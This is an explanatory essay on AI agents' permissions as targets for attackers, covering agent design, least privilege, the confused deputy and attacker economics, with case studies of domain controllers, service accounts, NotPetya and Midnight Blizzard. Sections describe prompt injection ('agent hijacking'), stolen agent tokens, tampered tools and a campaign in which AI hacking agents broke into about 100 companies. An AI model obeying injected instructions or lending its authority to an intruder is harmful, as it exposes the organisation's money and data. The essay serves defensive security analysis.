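# AI agents' permissions as an objective for attackers

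## What does an AI agent hold that an attacker could use?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, with credentials that let those tools act. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also open the invoice, compare it with the contract, write to the supplier and approve the payment. To do this, it needs permission to read private files, send messages and change records, and anyone who takes over the agent can use the same permissions. Security engineers have faced this problem before, for example with the servers that check logins across a company network and the accounts that automated programs run under. It is less clear whether the permissions that make an agent useful must also make it one of an attacker's first targets.

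Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May 2026. In one scenario from the guidance, an organisation sets up an agent to handle purchasing approvals and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

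The agencies invented this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur. But each step in it is ordinary, and it contains most of the ideas needed to think about agents as targets.

### The parts of an agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes an agent as a program running in a loop. A user or another program gives it a request. The program sends the model the information relevant to the task, including the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and results so far. The model's reply indicates which tool to use. The program calls that tool, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the process until either the model or the program's own logic ends the task. In this design, the program carries out the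 model's choices, so the model never accesses the finance system directly.

An agent's tools are often wrappers around existing interfaces, each with a description so that a model can pick the right one, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards group for online identity. One tool sends an email and another queries a database. The procurement agent would have one tool for searching contracts and another for approving payments.

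The service behind each tool checks who is making a request. A credential (a password, key or token) proves an identity and carries its permissions. Kasselman and colleagues hold that the model must have no access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them. This sensible rule protects the credentials, but an attacker who can steer the model's choice of tool doesn't need to see them. If the attacker gets the model to choose a fraudulent payment, the surrounding program will present the credential on the attacker's behalf.

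Many agents also have a memory of past requests, goals, and company documents that they can look up. The procurement agent's memory might include each supplier's prices and who normally approves what. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agentic systems often hold secrets such as access keys too, and conclude that having so much information in one place makes these systems "an attractive target for malicious actors". This is their judgement, and they cite no attacker who chose an agent for this reason.

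### How authority reaches the agent

Authority is everything a person, program or agent can cause to happen with its permissions, directly or through its tools. An agent gets authority in one of two ways.

A user can delegate access to an agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend doing this with OAuth, the standard commonly used to give one website access to a user's account on another. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent has requested. The server then issues the agent a token that identifies both the agent and the user it acts for. The agent never receives the user's password, and the token can cover much less than the user's whole account.

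The organisation can instead give the agent its own identity. The agent then authenticates with its own credentials and receives a token in its own name, with no user present. This suits work that runs overnight or serves a whole department.

In practice, according to South, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them did something. Some agents work independently for part of a job and on a user's behalf for the rest. Permissions are harder still to manage when an agent serves a team, because the members may have different permissions and, as of late 2025, no popular protocol supported shared agents.

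An attacker who controls an agent with one clerk's authority can do at most what the clerk can do, and less if the clerk granted only part of that authority. An agent with its own identity may give the attacker permissions that no single employee has. The procurement agent seems to have its own identity, since the attacker in the scenario uses it for actions "a normal user could not" perform. If other agents act on its outputs without checking them, the attacker can also influence what they do. No administrator granted that power, so a list of the agent's permissions would not show it.

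### Authority and competence

Suppose an attacker steals a purchasing clerk's password. The attacker now has the clerk's access to data and accounts, and the power to act in them, but still has to learn to navigate an unfamiliar finance system, find out which suppliers are due a payment, and write a contract amendment that nobody will question.

An attacker who controls the procurement agent can also use its competence, meaning what its model is skilled enough to do, as distinct from what anyone permits it to do. The model can read a contract, find the clause on payment terms and write to the supplier in a suitable tone, because the organisation deployed it for such work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners count the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems. This ability spares an employer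 from spelling out every step, and presumably it does the same for an attacker. The agencies liken a compromised agent to an insider threat, one that can use its legitimate access to take data or disable defences while it appears to work normally.

An agent's skill is useful to an attacker mainly because it comes with access. Anyone can rent a capable model, and an attacker with a stolen password could use one to work through an employee's account. A hijacked agent is already inside the organisation, connected to the right tools and supplied with the right documents. Without tools or private data, the same model can only return text, which is of little use to an attacker. Access is also easier to limit than skill. An administrator can remove a permission in a minute, whereas making an agent less competent generally means replacing its model with a weaker one, which defeats the purpose of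 having the agent.

Authority and competence together make up an agent's capability, and that is what an attacker gains by taking over an agent. (Computer scientists have long used "capability" in a narrower sense too, for an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may use a particular object.)

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice about authority is the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. Security engineers now use the term "blast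 radius" for the harm that can follow when an identity or a machine is compromised, and least privilege is chiefly a way to limit that harm.

Excess authority is any permission an agent has beyond what its current task requires. The May 2026 guidance gives two examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The procurement agent probably has some excess authority too. If it can access email outside the purchasing department, the organisation could remove that access and lose nothing. But the agent needs the power to approve payments to do its job, and if the organisation removed that power, it would have to put a person back in the agent's place. Strict least privilege would have made the attack in the scenario less damaging, but the agent would still have had some of the authority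 an attacker would most want.

Least privilege is also difficult to apply to agents in practice. A conventional program does what its code specifies, so an engineer can in principle work out which permissions it needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

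A program with well-chosen permissions can still use them for the wrong person. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, which he called a "nearly true story", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

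The customer never had permission to access the billing file. According to Hardy, the compiler code that produced the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them separate. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them.

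Least privilege would not have been enough here. The compiler needed to write only to the statistics file, but it had permission to write to the whole directory. Limiting it to that one file would have protected the billing records, but Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too. A customer could still have named that file and had the compiler ruin it. Hardy's own remedy was the ticket kind of capability. The customer hands over a ticket that both identifies a file and authorises the compiler to write to it, so a customer who holds no ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler there.

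Most systems instead rely on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program asks for a file by name, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the program's identity. If the procurement agent's access works this way, the finance system approves a request after checking that it came from the procurement agent. It does not check whether the idea for the payment came from the finance director or from a sentence in a supplier's email.

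That last possibility is real because an attacker can place text in what a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The text can be in an email, a web page or a shared document, and its writer needs no account on the victim's systems. NIST calls it "agent hijacking" when malicious instructions in such material cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre directly links prompt injection to Hardy's problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends viewing the attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", because the underlying technology draws no firm line between data and instructions. The troublemaker at Tymshare was a customer with access to the compiler, whereas a procurement agent reads mail from anyone who claims to have something to sell.

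### Three routes to the same authority

An attacker who wants what the procurement agent has can steal its credentials, hijack it, or tamper with the software it runs on.

Theft is the oldest method. Agents identify themselves to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal these when an organisation leaves them unchanged, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. The thief can then connect directly to the finance system as the agent. This bypasses the model, so training it to refuse suspicious requests doesn't help. The thief gets the agent's authority but must know how to use it. A stolen credential is useful only while it remains valid. Kasselman and colleagues want agents to use credentials that expire quickly, and they call fixed access keys an "antipattern", partly because they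 tend to last a long time and are hard to replace.

In a hijacking, the attacker uses prompt injection or other means to make the agent act for them, without taking its credentials. This gives the attacker the use of the agent's skill as well as its permissions, but control is less certain than with stolen credentials. The model may ignore or misread the planted text, and the attacker may not see what happens unless the agent sends something back.

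Tampering means changing something that the agent depends on. The agencies describe attackers who publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names, and agents that expose themselves to unvetted code by loading new software packages as they run. The attacker's gain depends on how the agent and its tools are connected. A currency converter that receives two numbers and returns a third has little authority for an attacker to use. But if the agent passes its own token to the converter, whoever controls the converter can steal the token by copying it. Tampering can also lead to hijacking, because a tool's output goes back to the model and can contain instructions.

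The procurement scenario starts with tampering, when the attacker compromises the minor tool. The agencies do not explain how that tool inherits the agent's privileges, but they then describe the attacker sending the agent carefully crafted requests, which is the confused deputy again. If an organisation guards only one route, an attacker may therefore enter by another and then switch to the guarded one. The attack also leaves poor evidence, because the finance system's log shows the procurement agent approving a payment, as it does every day. The agencies expect records that look this legitimate to delay detection.

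## Does more authority make a target more attractive?

The argument that agents will be prime targets is that attackers want authority and useful agents have it. By this reasoning, the more an agent is permitted to do, the harder attackers will try to compromise it.

This question combines three claims: that a compromise does more harm when the agent has more authority, that attackers prefer agents with more authority, and that attackers compromise those agents more often. The first could be true even if the other two are false.

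The claim that more authority allows more harm is close to true by definition, because an extra permission can add to the possible damage but can't reduce it. Some permissions add almost nothing, though. An attacker who can already approve payments through a procurement agent gains little if the agent can also book meeting rooms.

The claim that attackers prefer agents with more authority is about how attackers behave. An attacker can prefer an agent for its authority only if they have some idea what it is permitted to do, and they will attack it only if the attempt seems worth the trouble. The size of the possible damage doesn't establish that either condition is met.

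The number of successful attacks depends on defences as well as on how often attackers try. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on payment agents with a 0.1% success rate, and 100 attempts on mailbox agents with a 2% success rate. On average, they take over one payment agent and two mailbox agents, despite targeting payment agents ten times as often. A count of successful attacks is therefore poor evidence of what attackers wanted, unless failed attempts are counted too.

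### The attacker's expected gain

An attacker who wants money can compare targets by expected gain, which is the average profit from an attempt:

expected gain = (chance of success × value of the authority) − cost

The relevant value of an agent's authority is its worth to the attacker, which may differ from what the owner stands to lose. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) includes the costs of finding victims and turning access into money in the cost of an attack, and averages the gain over all attempts, including failures.

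The figures below are illustrative. Agent A reads one mailbox, and agent B approves payments.

| Target | Value of the authority | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $500 | 2% | $5 | $5 |
| Agent B | $200,000 | 0.1% | $150 | $50 |
| Agent B with half the authority | $100,000 | 0.1% | $150 | −$50 |
| Agent B with half the chance of a hijack | $200,000 | 0.05% | $150 | −$50 |

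B is twenty times harder to take over than A and still ten times more attractive, because its authority is worth four hundred times as much. But B's lead is fragile. If its owner halves either its authority or its chance of being hijacked, the attacker's gain of $50 becomes a loss of $50. (This assumes that half the authority is worth half as much. A thief who planned to steal $50,000 won't mind if the payment limit drops from $200,000 to $100,000.)

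"More attractive" here means more profitable per attempt. Per dollar, A is the better target, since $5 spent on A returns $10 on average, while $150 spent on B returns $200. An attacker with $150 and enough mailboxes to try would expect a profit of $150 from thirty attempts on agents like A, against $50 from a single attempt on B. Attacking B also requires a lot of money, because only one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attacker spends an average of $150,000 per success.

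The formula also gives a standard for defences. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models attacking as a strategy that spreads only while it is profitable, starts from the same condition for profitability. Rearranged, the condition means that an attack stops being profitable once the defender blocks a share of attempts equal to 1 − (cost ÷ value). That share is 99% for A and 99.925% for B, so B's defences, which stop 99.9% of attempts, aren't quite good enough. An owner who gives an agent more authority has to defend it better just to keep attacks unprofitable, unless the cost of attacking it rises in proportion.

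### What the authority is worth

B's payment limit can overstate its value to a thief, because turning access into money is, Herley argues, much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is good for only one or two transfers before the bank discovers the fraud, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Herley was writing about consumers' bank accounts, and a large payment to a plausible new supplier may take longer to arouse suspicion, but a thief would still have to keep the money for an agent that can approve $200,000 to be worth that much.

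Some attackers have goals other than money. A spy might value access to a minister's mailbox far more than the power to approve a ministry's invoices, and a vandal might want whichever agent can delete the most. Attackers therefore won't all rank the same agents in the same order. Extra permissions make an agent more attractive only to attackers who can use them.

### One attack against ten thousand agents

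The earlier examples had a single target per attempt, but the result changes if an attacker can spend a total of $5,000 on an attack that works equally well against any of 10,000 copies of agent A. At a 2% chance of success each, the attacker expects to get into 200 mailboxes worth a total of $100,000. The expected profit is $95,000, which is 1,900 times the expected gain from an attempt on B. Each mailbox costs 50 cents to attack, and the attacker would break even if the chance of success fell to 0.1%, the same as B's. Having little authority doesn't protect an agent from this attacker, even if the agent would be of little interest on its own.

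The 2% is an average, so the attacker's risk depends on how much the copies differ. If their owners have set them up differently, the attacker will probably get about 200 of them. If the copies are identical, the attack may work on all of them or none, which would give the attacker a 98% chance of losing $5,000 and a 2% chance of taking mailboxes worth $5 million.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes these two kinds of business. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of victims, while a targeted attack takes effort for each one. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, but Herley notes in his later paper that they are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. The developer of agent A might well notice an attack on 10,000 customers and fix every copy.

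In one sense, this supports the original argument that attackers go where the authority is, because ten thousand mailboxes at $500 each add up to $5 million, twenty-five times the value of B. But each owner of an agent A sees only one mailbox, and would underestimate the danger by looking at that agent's permissions alone.

### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

Far fewer internet users come to harm than would if every weak and valuable target drew an attacker. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because an attack on a large group must be profitable on average across the whole group, and many attacks that would work on somebody can't be.

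A thief who knows that a particular customer uses their dog's name as a bank password can easily rob the account. Florêncio and Herley suppose instead that the thief starts with a list of strangers. Perhaps one customer in a hundred uses a dog's name, and perhaps a program can find the dog's name for one in a hundred and the bank username for one in a hundred. The thief then gets into one account for every million customers tried, and has to share it with other thieves who will have thought of the same trick. The customers with bad passwords escape because finding them costs more than their accounts hold.

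A targeted attacker, by contrast, can't reach many victims, so she needs victims worth far more than the average. Herley's 2010 paper concludes that their value has to be both visible and concentrated in few hands. Wealth fits this well, since he reports that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, and so she ignores almost everybody. In a later paper, he calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in twenty to be profitable, she must find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest.

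The expected gain of $50 from attacking agent B assumed that the attacker already knew where to find it. An outsider who writes to a company often can't tell whether an agent reads the mail, let alone which payments it may approve. If only one company in 10,000 had an agent like B, an attacker who spent $150 on each company without knowing which ones had one would get back an average of two cents per company. An agent's authority doesn't attract outsiders who can't find out about it. This protection is weaker where many customers use the same product with the same tools, because an attacker can learn from the product's documentation what a typical copy may do.

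*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which two criminals obtained more than 100,000 working logins to organisations' private code stores. They sorted the organisations by the popularity of their websites and found Uber at the top, and Uber became the victim of a famous breach. The pair used only one other login before the police arrested them. These attackers did choose the target that looked most valuable, but they judged value by fame, which is only a rough guide to what a login permits. The organisations further down the list escaped because two people could not attack them all.

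### Attackers who can afford to make a loss

Florêncio and Herley's argument applies to thieves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, extends the calculation to attackers with other motives. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who can strike either a single agent or a model that many agents share. The shared model is the bigger prize, but it is better defended, and attacking it is more likely to bring the police or a government after the attacker.

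In this account, attacking the shared model becomes better than attacking a single agent only when enough agents depend on the model. The threshold is the extra cost of attacking the model, including the expected cost of punishment, plus the value of the single agent, divided by what the attacker gains from each agent on the model. For example, if the extra cost is $1 million and every agent is worth $500, the attacker should prefer the shared model once more than 2,001 agents use it. Better defences and a greater chance of punishment raise that number. A valuable shared model can therefore be an unattractive target, but that may change as more agents use it.

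An attacker who mainly wants to do damage, however, gives little weight to effort and risk, and so has a much lower threshold for attacking. Nagaraj and Lee infer that profit-seekers account for most attacks and mostly pick easy targets, while harm-seekers account for the worst attacks. If there is a 1% chance that somebody attacks the shared model, and this would do more damage than any theft, the worst 1% of outcomes consist entirely of such attacks.

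That result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, and it is hard to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%. But the distinction is useful when reading the record of past attacks. Thieves carried out most of the recorded attacks, so the record could make high-authority targets look safer from a hostile state than they are.

### When attacks get cheaper

For a long time, the cost of human labour was the main protection for the people at the bottom of the Uber list. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that language models would change this. Attackers had been able to study one rich victim closely or do the same simple thing to millions, but almost never both. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than software with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so attackers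 usually passed it over. A model that can find a flaw and then adapt to each victim without human help makes smaller groups of victims worth attacking. If 10% of attempts fail because the model has imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

In October 2026, the security firm NorForge's *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) described more than twenty exposed control panels for an AI hacking system that it linked to probable criminal use. In one campaign, which began on 25 September, a single hacker set agents on more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for roughly $5,000 in model fees, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). That is about $50 per successful breach. Sanabria calculates a cost of $4.17 per target and a failure rate of 90%. He considers this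 an inefficient way to hack, which makes the price more worrying, since a skilled attacker could presumably do better.

The campaign supplies two of the three numbers in the formula, a success rate of roughly 8% and a cost of about $4 per attempt. At those rates, any website worth more than $50 to the hacker was worth attacking. Nobody outside the campaign knows the third number, what the breaches were worth. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that the targets were mostly online shops and that Reuters could not establish whether the hacker stole any data. The $5,000 also excludes the hacker's own time and the work of turning access into money. Because the victims were websites, the campaign is evidence of what an attack costs, but not of whether attackers want AI agents' permissions.

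Suppose the price of attacking agents fell in the same way, cutting the cost of each attempt in the worked example by 90%. The expected gain from attacking A would rise from $5 to $9.50, and from attacking B, from $50 to $185. Attacking a lesser agent, with authority worth $100 and the same 2% chance of success as A, would go from an expected loss of $3 to an expected gain of $1.50, giving attackers a reason to try.

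Halving B's authority was enough to make an attack unprofitable at the old price, but at the new price the attacker would still expect to make $85. To make the attack unprofitable again, B's owner would have to cut the value of its authority from $200,000 to below $15,000, and an agent with that little authority might no longer do the job. Cheaper attacks therefore make more agents worth attacking and reduce the protection from a modest cut in permissions.

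AI also lets more people attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will reduce the supervision each attack needs and bring in people who previously lacked the skill. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that Google's threat intelligence group has seen both criminals and state-backed attackers increasingly use AI to automate their work. If the labour required kept attackers from using 100,000 logins in 2016, it now protects such logins much less.

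It is less clear which victims the extra attackers will choose. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that they will seek the largest total profit across many victims, accepting low success rates, rather than concentrate on one rich target. But easier access to skill can also help a criminal who used to rob small firms move up to large ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes this possibility in its risk models. It generally estimates more attacks overall, but fewer in one espionage scenario. These estimates come from models, and they don't settle whether high-authority agents will receive a larger share of the attempts or just more of them.

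A tenfold fall in the price of breaking in also doesn't make a successful theft ten times cheaper. A language model can read a stolen mailbox and pick out what is valuable, which used to take a person hours, but it can't stop a bank from reversing a transfer. And as more attackers buy the same cheap tools, more of them will attack the same victims, as the thieves did in Florêncio and Herley's example of the dog's name. If ten of them get into the same mailbox, they have to share the $500.

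## How did domain controllers and service accounts become standard targets?

Attackers targeted powerful machines and accounts on company networks long before anyone connected a language model to a finance system. Two of the best known are the domain controller, the server that checks logins and grants access across a Windows network, and the service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Both became standard targets, though for different reasons. A Windows network can't work without the domain controller's authority, but many service accounts had authority only because nobody had removed it.

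### What a domain controller does

A domain controller holds a copy of Active Directory, Microsoft's database of a company's users, computers and permissions. When an employee logs in, the domain controller checks the login against this database and issues a ticket, which is an encrypted proof of identity. When the employee opens a shared folder, the laptop uses that ticket to obtain another one for the file server. The file server accepts the second ticket without receiving the employee's password.

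This saves the company from keeping a separate list of passwords on every server, but every server then relies on the domain controller to verify users' identities. An attacker who controls the domain controller can pose as the finance director on the finance system or as an administrator on any other server. In guidance from September 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that control of Active Directory gives an attacker privileged access to all the systems and users it manages, and often to the company's cloud services. Removing the attacker can require resetting every user's password or even rebuilding the directory.

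Ransomware gangs encrypt a company's files and demand money to restore them. According to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), a gang needs accounts with high privileges and a central machine that can reach all the others before it can encrypt many machines at once. A domain controller supplies both. In one attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer, the intruder obtained an administrator's login and used it to gain access to a domain controller. From there, the intruder mapped the network, created new administrator accounts and tried to weaken the antivirus settings on other machines. Microsoft says its security software then cut off the accounts and the domain controller, and blocked the encryption on the machines it protected.

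Microsoft reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, in which a person directs the attack from inside the network. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller is also the main machine from which the ransomware spreads. The share of intruders who tried to reach a domain controller is almost certainly at least as high as the share who succeeded, so the 78% figure is better evidence of what attackers wanted than counts of successful attacks usually are. But Microsoft doesn't give the number of attacks or explain how it counts intruders who are removed early, so the share for all break-ins may well be lower.

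If both percentages describe the same attacks, then in about half of those that breached a domain controller, the ransomware spread mainly from another machine. Those attackers may have wanted the domain controller more for the accounts it holds than for its place in the network.

Most of these intruders got in somewhere else first. The domain controller is the most valuable machine in the network, and it is one of the easiest to find from inside because every computer has to be able to find it and it has to stay reachable for people to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that every ordinary user has enough permission to search Active Directory for weaknesses, and that intruders sometimes understand a company's directory better than the company does.

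### Maersk without its directory

On 27 June 2017, the malware now known as NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, attackers had spread it through the update system of M.E.Doc, the standard accounting program for firms doing business in Ukraine, and the prime suspects are Kremlin-backed hackers.

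Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a single server. Adam Banks, the company's technology chief, told a London conference in 2019 that a domain administrator had logged in to that server the day before NotPetya struck to inventory it. The malware found the administrator's credentials there and could then use them across the company's Windows machines. He said it infected 55,000 PCs and thousands of servers within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect" (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*). Maersk had already installed the security update for the best-known flaw that NotPetya exploited, but this made little difference because the malware could also spread with stolen logins.

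NotPetya destroyed 49,000 Maersk laptops, more than half of the company's servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications, along with the means of recovering them. Maersk had 150 domain controllers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. Each keeps a copy of the same directory, which protects a company if one breaks down, but not if malware reaches them all. Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, recalled that the company lost both its primary and its backup Active Directory and had no other copy. "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with," he said, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*.

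One domain controller, in an office in Ghana, was intact because a power cut had knocked it offline just before the attack. Maersk still took nine days to restore Active Directory, which Powell called "not good enough"; he thought it should take 24 hours. Until then, repaired Windows servers were of limited use because they had no working directory to check users against. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* reports that the company's mainframes and Linux machines escaped infection and could be recovered from backups. Banks put the lost revenue at $350 million.

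The case is strong evidence of how much a company depends on its domain controllers, but not that attackers seek them out. Banks called Ukraine the real target, and the malware wrecked whatever it could reach. The disaster began with a powerful credential on an obscure tax server, not an attack on a domain controller, so a company that wants to protect its directory also has to protect every machine where its administrators log in.

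### How service accounts collected authority

Suppose an administrator installs a program that copies the finance department's files at two every morning. The program needs an account, and because nobody is awake at that hour to approve a login by phone, the account has only a password, which the program stores. The first copy fails because the account lacks a permission. Working out which one could take an afternoon, so the administrator gives the account full administrator rights instead, and the backup works.

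Five years later, the administrator has left and nobody is sure what the account is for. To change its password, somebody would have to find every program that uses it, and any they missed would stop working, so the password stays the same. The account also keeps its administrator rights, because whoever removed them would be blamed if the backups failed, and nobody would notice the improvement if they didn't.

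Guo (2025) writes in *Microsoft's guidance to help mitigate critical threats to Active Directory Domain Services* that many service accounts have weak or non-expiring passwords, and that excess permissions often come from old set-ups or poor access control. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, some service accounts belong to the domain administrators group, so one program's password can give access to the whole network.

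The number of such accounts makes the neglect easier to understand. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* cites February 2026 research by the security firm Obsidian on machine identities, which include service accounts, keys and certificates. The research found that they outnumber people by more than 100 to one in many large organisations, and that only 12% of organisations have fully automated managing them from creation to removal. Obsidian has an interest in making the problem look large, but even at ten to one, a company with 5,000 employees would have 50,000 machine identities to keep track of.

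Kerberoasting, an attack public since 2014, lets an intruder with any ordinary login on a Windows network recover a service account's password if that password is weak. Guo still listed it among the critical threats to Active Directory in December 2025.

A typical service account has much less authority than a domain controller but is easier to take over. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that attackers increasingly target the identities of applications, scripts and cloud services, which have elevated privileges but often less protection than users' accounts. A neglected account with moderate authority can therefore be a better target than a well-guarded one with more. Guo calls a successful Kerberoasting attack a possible "stepping stone" to control of the whole domain, so an intruder who wants the domain controller has a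 reason to take over service accounts first.

### Microsoft's forgotten test application

In the cloud, an application can have its own identity and permissions, much like a service account. Russian spies used one such application to gain access to the email of Microsoft's leadership.

The intruders belonged to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023, they guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login check. From there, they took over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). They used its permissions to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes.

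Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had entered "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The spies had at first been looking for information about themselves. At that point, Microsoft had found no evidence that they had reached any source code. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the spies had been using information from the emails to get into source code and internal systems. They were also trying out passwords and keys, some of which customers had shared with the company by email. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the spies had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

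Authority seems to matter more in an intruder's second choice of target than in the first. The spies tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts and got into the test account, which they probably didn't choose for its authority. Once inside, they looked for an application with more access and found one. Ransomware gangs do much the same, entering a network wherever they can and then heading for the domain controller.

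Microsoft's statements don't give a reason for an old test application to have a route into executives' email, and it is hard to think of one. The company said that if the same team set up the test environment today, its rules would require a second login check. That check would have made the account harder to enter, but would not by itself have removed the application's permissions. Without those permissions, the attackers might have gained little from guessing the password.

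Attackers still use such identities. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, September 2026) describes intruders who used compromised service principals, which are application identities in Microsoft's cloud, to delete resources and reach more credentials. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted 18 hours and that the intruders deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents to search for application credentials that companies have left exposed, according to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026).

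### Guarding the domain controller

Security engineers tried to protect the domain controller by limiting who can control it, and from where. They couldn't take away its permissions because it would be useless if it couldn't grant access, and attackers would go after any other server that took over the job.

The main defence is tiered administration. A company puts its domain controllers in the top tier, along with anything else that could control them, and sorts its other machines into lower tiers. No account can manage machines in a tier above its own, and top-tier accounts must never expose their credentials to machines in a lower tier. Everybody can still use the top tier's services, which they need to log in. At Maersk, this would have kept the domain administrator from logging in to the tax server. Somebody with a less privileged account would have made the inventory, and the malware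 would have found a less powerful credential.

The rule works only if administrators have somewhere safe to log in. If an administrator manages the domain controller from the same laptop they use for email, an attacker who infects the laptop can wait for them to log in to the controller. The usual solution is a dedicated workstation, a second computer used only for administration. Microsoft has since applied a similar idea more widely. In three months of 2024, it gave its software production teams 15,000 new, locked-down devices, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*.

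Careful administrators also keep other work off the domain controller, since each extra program is another possible way in. They lose little by doing this because the machine's job is narrow. It handles logins, tickets and settings in fixed formats, and never needs to open a supplier's email or read a web page. But administrators can't cut it off completely, even during an attack, without stopping everybody's work. Microsoft now sells partial containment meant to block a breached domain controller's harmful activity within three minutes while people continue to log in.

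The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners judge that Microsoft's current version of the tiered model makes many attacks on Active Directory much harder and some impossible, and that it pushes intruders towards riskier methods that defenders are more likely to notice. Their opinion is useful because they see many intrusions, but it isn't a measurement of how well the model works.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the ransomware cases that Microsoft worked on one year. According to an IT World Canada article about an older edition of Microsoft's annual security report, 96% of the victims had insufficient controls on access to privileged accounts or on movement between machines. We can't tell from this figure whether the controls help, because it covers only companies that were attacked, and those that escaped may have had equally poor controls. It is better evidence that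 adoption was slow. The 78% figure from 2025 also suggests slow adoption, because intruders would probably not reach domain controllers so often if most of their victims had isolated them properly.

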